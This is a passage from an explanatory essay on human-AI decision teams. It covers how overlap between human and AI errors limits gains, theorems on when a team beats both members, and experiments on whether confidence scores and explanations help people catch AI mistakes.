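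To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to show similar confidence scores to people whose errors overlap with the AI's to different degrees, and see whether the scores help more when there is less overlap. The only part of the 2020 experiment that might have varied the overlap was the missing marital status, and that barely changed the AI. Accuracy may also have stayed the same because people switched too rarely even when the AI was very likely to be right, or because the gain was too small to detect.

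Zhang and colleagues also didn't quantify the overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses excess joint error, the share of cases that both the person and the AI get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. In the income task, people were wrong 35% of the time and the AI 25% of the time. With independent errors, both would be wrong on 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9% of trials, which is three or four of the 40. A higher share would indicate overlap. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the experiment produced the data needed to calculate excess joint error.

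Using crowd workers as participants probably increased the overlap between human and AI errors. Crowd workers have no special knowledge of incomes, and the AI had almost all the information they had about each person. A loan officer who has met the applicant, or a doctor who has examined the patient, knows things that aren't in the record. Their errors may well be more distinct from the AI's, so the lack of improvement in crowd workers' accuracy is weak evidence about whether scores would help these experts.

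Papantonis and Belle's version of the task gives the proposal some support. They chose profiles so that a quarter were hard for people and easy for the AI, a quarter were the reverse, and the rest were hard or easy for both. Accuracy improved significantly in three of their four groups on profiles where people were unsure and the AI was confident. It hardly changed where people were confident and the AI was not, because people mostly kept their own answers. This roughly fits the idea that AI advice helps people mainly on cases they find harder than the AI does. However, one of the three groups that improved saw only the AI's predictions, so people could make this gain without confidence scores.

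A larger experiment on the same census data, *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023), can be used to estimate the overlap that Zhang and colleagues did not measure. About 59 people in each group judged 20 profiles, each giving five facts about a person. The AI was right on 70% of the profiles. People working alone averaged 72.1% accuracy, and people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence score averaged 72.0%. Seeing the AI's output made people agree with it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

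Ma and colleagues attribute the limited gains in their experiment partly to the small number of profiles that only the person or only the AI got right. Judging by their figures, this is at most part of the explanation. People working alone were right on about 80% of the profiles that the AI got right. To average 72% overall, they must have been right on about 54% of those it got wrong. The errors did overlap, since both were wrong on about 14% of profiles, compared with 8% if their errors had been independent. But exactly one of the two was right on about 30% of profiles, and someone who could always tell which one was right would have scored about 86%.

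No confidence score could identify all of those cases, but a crude rule would have helped. In a preliminary test with 30 other people, Ma and colleagues looked at the profiles that either the person or the AI got right, but not both. Believing the AI when its confidence was above 70%, and the person otherwise, picked the right side about two-thirds of the time. That rule would score roughly 76% in the main experiment. The people who saw the confidence scores got 72%, so they seem to have missed a gain of about 4 points that was available despite the overlap.

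One possible reason is that people don't know how good their own answer is. If the AI's confidence is 65%, someone who is guessing has reason to switch to its answer, but someone who is 90% likely to be right has reason not to. To address this, Ma and colleagues used each participant's earlier answers to estimate how likely that person was to be right on each profile. They used the estimates in three displays. The first showed the estimate alongside the AI's confidence. The second asked for the participant's answer before revealing the AI's, but only on profiles where the participant seemed more likely than the AI to be right. The third hid the AI's answer on those profiles and showed only an explanation. Average accuracy with the three displays was between 75.4% and 76.7%. Only the second was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone, though the other two fell just short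 of significance.

It isn't clear how badly people need this help. In a small study, Ma and colleagues found no relationship between how confident people were and how accurate they were. Alufaisan and colleagues studied a much larger sample of people judging incomes and reoffending, and found that people were more accurate when they felt more confident, with a correlation of 0.48.

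## What distinct errors make possible and what they require

Two people can each work with an equally accurate AI and still have very different chances of improving on it, depending on how often the person and the AI are both right, how often only one is, and how often both are wrong. From those counts, we can work out how the proposal by Zhang and colleagues would affect accuracy.

### The same accuracy with different overlap

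Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly and an AI diagnoses 75 correctly. Each patient has either a cold or flu, so whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. Their errors could overlap heavily or very little:

| Patients | Heavy overlap | Little overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 7 | 25 |
| Only the doctor right | 2 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 5 |

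A doctor who always knew which answer to believe would misdiagnose only the patients that both the doctor and the AI got wrong. This doctor would diagnose 77 patients correctly if the doctor's and the AI's errors overlapped heavily, and 95 if they overlapped little. With heavy overlap, even knowing exactly when the AI was wrong would add only two correct diagnoses to the AI's 75.

Real doctors settle only some disagreements correctly. If q is the share they settle correctly, they get 68 + 9q patients right with heavy overlap and 50 + 45q with little overlap. To beat the AI, q has to be above 78% in the first case and above 56% in the second, which are the shares a doctor would settle correctly by always siding with the AI.

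Distinct errors also increase the possible loss. If the doctor settles only 40% of disagreements correctly, the total is 71.6 with heavy overlap but 68 with little. At 50%, both totals are 72.5, halfway between the doctor's accuracy and the AI's. If the doctor is right on a share p of cases, the AI is right on a share a, they disagree on a share D, and the doctor settles a share q of those disagreements correctly, the final accuracy is (p + a)/2 + D(q − ½). More disagreement therefore increases the effect of settling disagreements well or badly. But the same habit can produce a different q depending on how much the errors overlap. A doctor who ignores the AI gets 70 patients right either way, which means settling 22% of disagreements correctly with heavy overlap and 44% with little.

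The formula also shows why a confidence score could help more when errors are distinct. A score that raises q by 10 percentage points gains 4.5 patients per 100 when the errors overlap little and 0.9 when they overlap heavily. Most experiments would be too small to detect a gain of 0.9.

But q may not rise. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, the groups that worked with the AI were about as accurate as if they had settled every disagreement with a coin toss.

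### When a team beats both of its members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a theorem about when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. They describe each decision with three digits, which show whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 101 means the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer.

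The theorem uses two conditions. Human correction means that when the person and the AI disagree and the final decision matches the person's answer, the person is right more often than not (Pr(101) > Pr(010)). Algorithmic correction means that when they disagree and the final decision matches the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than not (Pr(011) > Pr(100)). If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone exactly when both conditions hold.

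The proof uses the cases where the person overrules the AI, since the team's answers differ from the AI's only there. In 101 cases the team is right and the AI is wrong, and in 010 cases the reverse is true, so the team's accuracy minus the AI's is Pr(101) − Pr(010). By the same reasoning, the team's accuracy minus the person's is Pr(011) − Pr(100).

In the example with little overlap, suppose the doctor keeps the right answer for 15 of the 20 patients that only the doctor diagnosed correctly, and switches to the AI's answer for 15 of the 25 that only the AI diagnosed correctly. The team then diagnoses 80 patients correctly. That is 5 more than the AI alone, because the doctor overrules the AI correctly 15 times and wrongly 10 times. It is 10 more than the doctor alone, because switching helps 15 times and hurts 5 times.

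If one party is known to be more accurate, only one condition needs checking, because a team that beats the stronger party also beats the weaker one. That condition is human correction when the AI is stronger and algorithmic correction when the person is stronger.

The theorem identifies what a gain consists of but doesn't predict when people will achieve one. It does show why trust calibration may not be enough. A doctor who settles 70% of disagreements with the AI correctly, whichever side is right, follows good advice and rejects bad advice more often than not. If the doctor's and the AI's errors overlap little, that doctor gets 81.5 patients right on average, compared with the AI's 75, but the same skill yields only 74.3 if their errors overlap heavily.

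*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives equations for decision accuracy when software shows its answer before the doctor has given one. The doctor and AI together outperform the AI alone when the doctor's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. This is the same condition as for human correction, except that the doctor gives no first answer. The equations also show that the amount of reliance reveals little about decision quality. Someone who follows seven of ten recommendations from an AI that is right on seven could get all ten decisions right, or only four.

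### Seven sets of clinical decisions

Campagner and colleagues applied their theorem to seven sets of decisions by clinicians, who gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final choice. In three of the seven, the clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. The published counts give these figures:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Cases only one got right | Disagreements settled correctly | Share needed to beat both |
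|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 33% | 49% | 56% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 30% | 55% | 68% |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 29% | 52% | 68% |
| Small-bowel inflammation (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 21% | 56% | 57% |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 27% | 58% | 55% |
| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 24% | 69% | 58% |
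| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 34% | 86% | 52% |

The last column is the share of disagreements that clinicians would settle correctly by always choosing whichever was more accurate overall, their own answers or the AI's. It excludes the few cases where clinicians changed an answer that the AI agreed with.

The knee and colorectal studies are further evidence that distinct errors are not enough. In both, the clinician was right and the AI wrong in about 14% of cases, so clinicians could have corrected the AI about equally often. The knee study had more room for improvement overall, since always choosing the correct answer when either was right would have given 95% accuracy there and 87% in the colorectal study. But the radiologists reading knee scans settled 49% of disagreements correctly, slightly worse than a coin toss. The endoscopists settled 69% correctly, and only their team gained.

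All four teams that failed to gain had an AI that was more accurate than the clinicians. These clinicians seem to have listened to the AI too little. In Campagner and colleagues' counts, the radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements, and were wrong in 238 of those 440. Clinicians in the other three studies without a gain kept their own answer in 68% to 74% of disagreements, compared with only 47% for the endoscopists in the colorectal study. These counts do not fit well with Campagner and colleagues' suggestion that the clinicians fell into a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A stronger AI also makes the standard harder to meet, because it is right in more of the disagreements.

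These data have other limits. In five of the seven studies, the researchers simulated the AI and chose where it would fail. A real system's errors might overlap more with the clinicians'. The spinal study, which showed the largest gain, used only 12 X-rays. Some of the improvement may also have come from clinicians looking at a case twice. In the colitis study, clinicians made 70 more correct decisions after seeing the AI's answer than before. But 37 of those 70 came from cases where the clinician and the AI had first agreed, mostly on a wrong answer that the clinician then corrected. The AI's wrong answer can hardly have prompted those corrections.

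### An experiment that moved the AI's errors

A better test would keep the AI's accuracy the same and change only which cases it gets wrong. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* reports such an experiment with 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online game that helps Alzheimer's research. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judge whether blood is flowing or stalled. The volunteers first judged 40 videos alone. After practising with a simulated AI, they judged another 40 with its recommendations.

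Every version of the AI was right on 30 of the 40 videos. In nine of its ten mistakes, one version called a flowing vessel stalled. Another version called a stalled vessel flowing in nine of its ten, and a third made five mistakes of each kind. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels, so they were well placed to catch the first version's mistakes.

Among the 33 volunteers of middling skill, those who worked with the first version improved from 70% to 80%, above the AI's 75%. Accuracy rose from 68% to 72% and from 66% to 70% with the other two versions, and neither rise was statistically significant. This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI helps more when it fails on cases that people find easy. However, only eight of these volunteers used the first version, and the three versions did not differ significantly across all 58 volunteers. The volunteers also saw no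 confidence scores or explanations, so the experiment does not show whether those help more when errors are distinct.

### Measuring how far errors overlap

The most useful measures for a particular team come from the four-way table. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* calls the share of cases that only the person gets right the "opportunity", and the share that only the AI gets right the "risk". A team that always picked the correct answer when either party had it would be more accurate than the better party alone by the smaller of these shares. That is 2 percentage points in the example with heavy overlap and 20 in the one with little overlap. The opportunity may be small in practice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of their items.

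Researchers who compare human and machine vision often use a single number called error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced in another paper titled *Beyond Accuracy*. It starts from the share of cases on which both parties are right or both are wrong. Two accurate parties will often both be right by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected if their errors were independent. It then divides by the largest possible excess over chance:

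κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This is Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard measure of agreement, applied to whether answers are right instead of to the answers themselves. For the doctor and the AI, the agreement expected by chance is 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60. With heavy overlap, they are both right or both wrong on 91 of the 100 patients, so κ = 0.31/0.40, or about 0.78. With little overlap, the observed agreement is 0.55 and κ is about −0.13, so their errors coincide slightly less often than they would by chance.

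Error consistency can be misleading when the two parties differ in accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the range of values κ can take depends on that difference. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, the doctor is right on 70 and the AI on 95, and the doctor is also wrong on all five that the AI gets wrong. The doctor can never correct the AI, but κ is only about 0.22. Someone who looked only at κ might conclude that the two made usefully distinct errors.

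For image recognition, *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and AI models. People also differ from each other. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tested how people and models group visual elements, κ between pairs of people averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The same paper shows that κ can be rewritten as a measure of how closely a model's successes follow the share of people who get each item right. A high κ therefore means the model tends to fail on items people also find hard, as Zhang and colleagues suspected of their AI. Newer models are not necessarily more distinct from people by this measure. The correlation between a model's successes and people's was 0.53 for SigLIP, an image model that was more accurate than people on this test, and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

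The clinical data also show that κ alone is a poor predictor of whether a team gains. In the knee study, errors were almost independent (κ of about 0.04), but the team did not gain. The team in the colorectal study did gain, with a κ of about 0.36.

### Similar skill and separate mistakes

A hospital that wants a second opinion could ask another doctor or an AI. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) studied when a person and an AI make a better pair than two people or two AIs. Complementary performance is a different standard, which compares the pair with each member alone. In the study, a statistical model combined the two answers, so the pairs didn't have to settle disagreements themselves.

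The researchers asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same 4,800 images. The statistical model assumes that each person or network gives every category a hidden score. The strength of a person's signal, a_H, is how far the correct category's score tends to stand above the others, and a_M is the same for the network. If σ is the size of the random variation in the scores and ρ is the correlation between the two parties' variations, the pair's accuracy increases with

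r = √[(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ·a_H·a_M) / (σ²(1 − ρ²))]

For two equally strong parties this simplifies to (a/σ)·√[2/(1 + ρ)], so a lower correlation makes the pair more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, and about 0.7 between two people or two networks. If all the people and networks are equally strong, r is about 1.20 times a/σ for a person paired with a network, and about 1.08 times a/σ for two people or two networks.

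That advantage disappears if one side is much stronger. With those correlations, the formula implies that a network is better paired with a second network than with a person once its signal is about 1.27 times as strong as the person's. If the person's and the network's scores were uncorrelated, the limit would rise to about 2.4 times. The experiments broadly agreed, with mixed pairs coming out ahead only within a fairly narrow range of differences in accuracy.

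The same experiments show that confidence scores can be valuable when errors are distinct. On the most distorted images, the statistical model got 74.8% right when it used confidence from both the people and the networks, 73.8% without the people's confidence, and 70.1% without the networks' confidence. But the model had learned from earlier images how each party's confidence related to the truth and to the other party's answers, and a doctor looking at a score of 80% usually has no such record.

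### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

Without that record, the natural rule of following whoever is more confident can be less accurate than either party alone, even if both parties' confidence is perfectly calibrated. This follows from a theorem that Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will in some situations be less accurate than even the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

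A small example shows how this can happen. Of nine patients, two have colds and seven have flu. The doctor cannot tell the two colds from six of the flu cases, so gives all eight patients a 75% chance of flu, and is certain that the ninth has flu. The AI gives the two patients with colds and that ninth patient a 67% chance of a cold, and gives the other six a 100% chance of flu. Both are perfectly calibrated. For the two patients with colds, the doctor's 75% confidence in flu is higher than the AI's 67% confidence in a cold, so the rule follows the doctor and gets both wrong. The doctor alone also gets two wrong, but the AI alone gets only one wrong. If the roles of the doctor and the AI are reversed for nine more such patients, each makes three mistakes over all 18 patients, and the rule makes four.

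The doctor's 75% is accurate as an average over eight patients, but not for the two on whom the AI disagrees. Someone with records of past cases could notice that this combination of answers always means a cold. Peng and colleagues argue that a reliable gain needs either this kind of joint information or independence between the two parties' predictions, neither of which a confidence score provides.

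Under the theorem, the only safe way to work together is for one party to make all the decisions and the other to overrule it only when completely certain. A confidence of 95% is not enough, because it may be far too high in the cases where the two disagree. The result applies specifically to counting correct decisions. If the goal is instead to give probabilities with low squared error, averaging the two parties' probabilities will never do worse than the less accurate party.

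This result covers the worst case. Simple rules can still work on a particular task, as the confidence rule did in the preliminary test by Ma and colleagues, but they could know that it worked only because they had collected both parties' answers and the correct answers.

### When the AI's quality is uncertain

Checking predictions against real outcomes can be slow or expensive. A scientist can get an AI's predictions for a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but has to run the experiments to find out whether the predictions were right. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied what someone in this position can safely do. The scientist knows how good their own forecasts are and how the AI's forecasts compare with their own, but not how closely the AI's forecasts match the actual results.

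If the scientist knew that last fact, any new information in the AI's forecasts would help. Otherwise, whether a gain is guaranteed depends on how the scientist's and the AI's errors are related. Suppose the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative, and its errors are unrelated to the scientist's or tend to go in the opposite direction. The scientist can then compare the AI's forecast with what their own would lead them to expect, and adjust their own a small way in the direction of the difference. Byun and Wilder prove that this reduces the average squared error for any AI that meets those conditions.

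When the errors tend to go in the same direction, a gain is guaranteed only if γ < δv. Here γ is the largest covariance between the scientist's and the AI's errors that the scientist considers possible, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the scientist's own forecasts that is error. A more accurate scientist has a smaller v, so for a given δ, the limit on γ is lower. If δ is 0.5, for example, γ has to be below 0.1 when v is 0.2 and below 0.025 when v is 0.05.

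Byun and Wilder then compared forecasts by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on a collection of forecasting questions and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. Asking the model to reason against the obvious answer reduced the correlation to 0.50 on the forecasting questions and −0.34 on the experiments. Even then, cautious use of the AI's forecasts lowered squared error by less than 1% on the questions and by about 6% on the experiments, compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

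### Knowing about a gain in advance

All of these measures depend on knowing the right answers. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) discusses the objection that complementary performance is therefore of little use when someone has to decide. A doctor may know that the doctor and the AI together did better last year than either did alone, but that does not show whether to believe the AI about today's patient, and a doctor who already had the answer would not need the AI.

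Ferrario and colleagues reply by treating past gains as a track record. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in accepting a computer's output if the process behind it usually gives good results, and apply it to the person and the AI working together. If a clinic's doctors and software have repeatedly done better together than apart, a patient has some reason to accept their joint diagnosis. The record is only one kind of evidence, since a bad doctor and a bad AI might also do slightly better together. The gain also has to be worth the extra time and effort, so Ferrario and colleagues suggest subtracting an amount for these, with each institution deciding how much accuracy must improve to justify an hour of a specialist's time.

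The reply is convincing to patients and regulators, who must decide whether to accept a way of working. It helps the doctor much less, because a good overall record does not show which side to take in a particular disagreement. A clinic can at least measure the four-way table in a trial before it adopts a system. The table would show the most the doctors could gain, and the trial would show how often they settled disagreements correctly.

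A track record can also go out of date when the AI changes. Suppose the doctor in the example with little overlap settles 60% of disagreements correctly. The team gets 77 patients right, compared with 75 for the AI alone. An update then fixes five of the AI's mistakes, all on patients whom the doctor had diagnosed correctly. The AI now gets 80 right. The doctor and the AI disagree on 40 patients instead of 45, and if the doctor still settles 60% of those correctly, the team gets 79 right. That is better than the team did before the update, but slightly worse than the AI would now do alone.

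## The view that explanations persuade whether or not the AI is right

A local explanation usually gives reasons for the AI's answer and few or none against it. Some researchers therefore regard it as an argument that makes people more likely to accept the answer, whether it is right or wrong. A doctor who reads that sneezing and a headache point to flu will find flu more plausible, even if the patient has a cold.

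Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, provided the best-known evidence for this view. They concluded that explanations should be "informative, instead of just convincing", so that a reader can tell when to be suspicious of the AI's reasoning.

### An AI no more accurate than its users

Bansal and colleagues first pointed out a weakness in earlier research. They listed eight studies, including Lai and Tan's work on hotel reviews, in which AI advice with explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI would have done better alone. In one, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 without the AI and $232,000 with it, while the AI was off by $200,000. When the AI is much more accurate than its users, explanations could produce such results merely by persuading people to follow its advice.

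The researchers removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Two equally accurate parties are right equally often when they disagree, so persuasion alone should leave accuracy about the same, and any real improvement would have to come from better judgement.

The researchers recruited 1,626 workers on Mechanical Turk. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and some answered 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews (84%) in each set and on 13 of the 20 questions. After screening, each version of each task had about 100 workers. Workers learned after each answer whether it was right. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, so always copying the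 AI would not earn it.

One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The other groups saw the answer, the score and an explanation. One-answer explanations highlighted the words that most favoured the AI's answer. Two-answer explanations also highlighted the words that favoured the alternative, in another colour. Adaptive explanations covered one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was less confident. The LIME algorithm selected the words to highlight. On each review task, one extra group instead saw phrases picked by a researcher, to test whether better explanations would help more.

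For the LSAT questions, the explanations were arguments of up to two sentences. A researcher condensed the preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same tone and at a similar length. The AI's wrong answers therefore came with arguments about as polished as those for the right answers.

On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, the AI 84%, and people who saw its answers and confidence scores 89%. People who also saw one-answer explanations got 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 2 points because accuracy varied little between workers, so a large benefit from explanations is unlikely. On the other two tasks, people who saw answers and scores also beat both the AI and people working alone. Their relative improvement over people alone was 2.2% on the book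 reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT questions. No type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than answers and confidence scores alone in any task.

These averages combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, one-answer explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on only 8, so a small gain on the 42 can cancel a large loss on the 8. For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 93% to 95% on the 42 and lowered it from 60% to 50% on the 8, each worker would, on average, get about 0.8 more reviews right in the first group and 0.8 fewer in the second. Average accuracy would stay about the same.

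Such a shift can matter even if the average doesn't change. Bansal and colleagues worry that explanations could reassure doctors and make them more compliant, and so less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

Showing evidence for both answers reduced the problem in a pilot study, presumably because it reminded workers to consider the alternative. Without the reminder, a worker might stop reading after a highlighted first sentence full of praise and miss the review's negative ending. But two-answer explanations were no better than one-answer explanations when the AI was right.

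Adaptive explanations were meant to combine the strengths of both. People who saw them agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but they were not significantly more accurate. Even on the 25 beer reviews where it was least confident, the AI was right 18 times, so workers who became more suspicious still had to work out which seven answers were wrong.

### What the results mean for distinct errors

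On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people and the AI seem to have made distinct errors, which is the condition Zhang and colleagues proposed. The AI was right on many items that workers found hard, and people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, which would have been very unlikely if their errors had overlapped heavily. Explanations still added nothing, which is further evidence that distinct errors are not enough.

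The confidence scores fit the proposal better, because people who saw them achieved complementary performance. The scores were informative, since on the beer reviews the AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was most confident about and 18 of the other 25. Someone who followed the AI on the first 25 and judged the rest alone with 82% accuracy would score 89%, the same as these workers. This calculation is slightly generous, because the reviews the AI was less confident about are probably harder for people too.

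However, every group that saw the AI's answers also saw its confidence scores, so it's unclear how much, if any, of the seven-point gain over people working alone came from the scores. When the researchers analysed 409 workers' descriptions of how they had used the AI, only 90 mentioned using its confidence.

The book reviews are an exception to the claim that explanations persuade people of wrong answers. One-answer explanations raised accuracy on them by about 5 points when the AI was wrong. This is weak evidence, because five points on eight reviews is less than half a review per worker. But it makes sense that an argument for a wrong answer would persuade fewer people when they can easily see that the answer is wrong. Most people could spot most of the AI's mistakes on this task, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such clear mistakes taught workers to rely on it less. On the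 book reviews, 30% of workers said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on the beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT questions.

Bansal and colleagues also report that people's errors overlapped with the AI's most on the book reviews, which would explain why the AI helped least there. But that overlap is hard to reconcile with people spotting most of the AI's mistakes. People alone were right on about 85% of these reviews in a pilot, and the AI was right on 84%, so the reviews that only the person got right must have been about as common as those that only the AI got right. If people could correct most of the AI's mistakes, the AI could have corrected about as many of theirs. People's mistakes may have been careless slips scattered over many reviews, so workers never noticed a type of review on which the AI was clearly better.

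### Explanations as a sign of competence

An explanation could persuade people who read it carefully and find it convincing. It could also persuade people who barely read it, if they take the presence of reasons as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom examine each explanation, because this takes effort, and instead form a general impression of the AI and follow it. The descriptions that Bansal and colleagues collected give this some support. About 42% of the workers who had seen explanations said they used them, but only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlighted words to skim the review faster.

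If people follow bad advice because they don't think about it, making them think should help. Buçinca and colleagues tested this by showing 199 crowd workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was. It found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. The screen listed everything the AI had recognised, so an attentive worker could notice that something was missing.

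Some workers saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how often workers found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates:

| Meals | No AI | Explained advice shown immediately | Advice delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

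The AI's advice did great harm when it was wrong. Delaying the advice or making people ask for it undid nearly half of that harm. People followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, down from 64%. But overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures in the table imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on meals the AI got right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this smaller loss cancelled most of the gain.

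The experiment supports the idea that much overreliance comes from not thinking about the advice. It is weaker evidence about the effect of explanations, because no group saw the AI's suggestions without them. One of the groups that saw advice immediately was also shown the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but this made no significant difference to overreliance.

The versions that made workers think also seemed more complex to them. In general, workers handled the AI's mistakes best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose a design by its user ratings might pick one that lets more mistakes through.

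The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split workers into two halves by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. Both halves became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But the share who also chose the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among workers with a high need for cognition and from 3% to 6% among the others, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

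### Clinicians and a biased model

Experts might be harder to mislead because they know enough to recognise a bad reason. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) was a cause.

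Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

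Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. Jabbour and colleagues estimate that heatmaps improved accuracy with the biased models by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a small harm.

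The heatmaps did not protect reliably against the biased models, even though they showed that the models were using irrelevant information. For patients over 80, for example, they highlighted areas of low bone density. But a heatmap shows only which parts of an image a model used. The clinician still has to work out that the model may be estimating the patient's age from the bones and using that estimate to predict pneumonia.

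These results only partly support the persuasion view. If heatmaps made clinicians more likely to accept any prediction, adding them should have made the biased models more harmful, but the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The experiment is stronger evidence that explanations can fail to help experts notice a model's bias than that explanations mislead experts.

In a smaller study of specialists, explanations also added little benefit beyond the AI's predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

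### Explanations written by language models

Language models such as ChatGPT usually give reasons that support their answers but may not reflect how the model arrived at them. The persuasion view therefore applies to these reasons even more directly than to a chart of features.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people AI answers to hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of the answers were wrong. Adding an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when the AI was right and lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% when the AI was wrong. People rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was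 wrong, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

On these figures, explanations would raise overall accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 30% of the time. One reason is that Kim and colleagues chose questions that people had answered worse than chance in a pilot study. Few participants would have answered correctly on their own, so a persuasive wrong answer could do only limited harm. Experts on a familiar task would be right more often without the AI, so persuasive wrong answers could lower their accuracy more.

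The content of the explanations still mattered. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied on wrong answers less when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. Some people must therefore have read closely enough to notice the contradiction, rather than treating the explanation merely as a sign of competence. Links to sources also reduced overreliance.

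*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive wording makes people rely more on the AI. The researchers asked 320 people to predict either incomes or whether students would pass a class, with predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o to help them. A quarter of the participants saw only the AI's predictions. The others also saw explanations that were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy.

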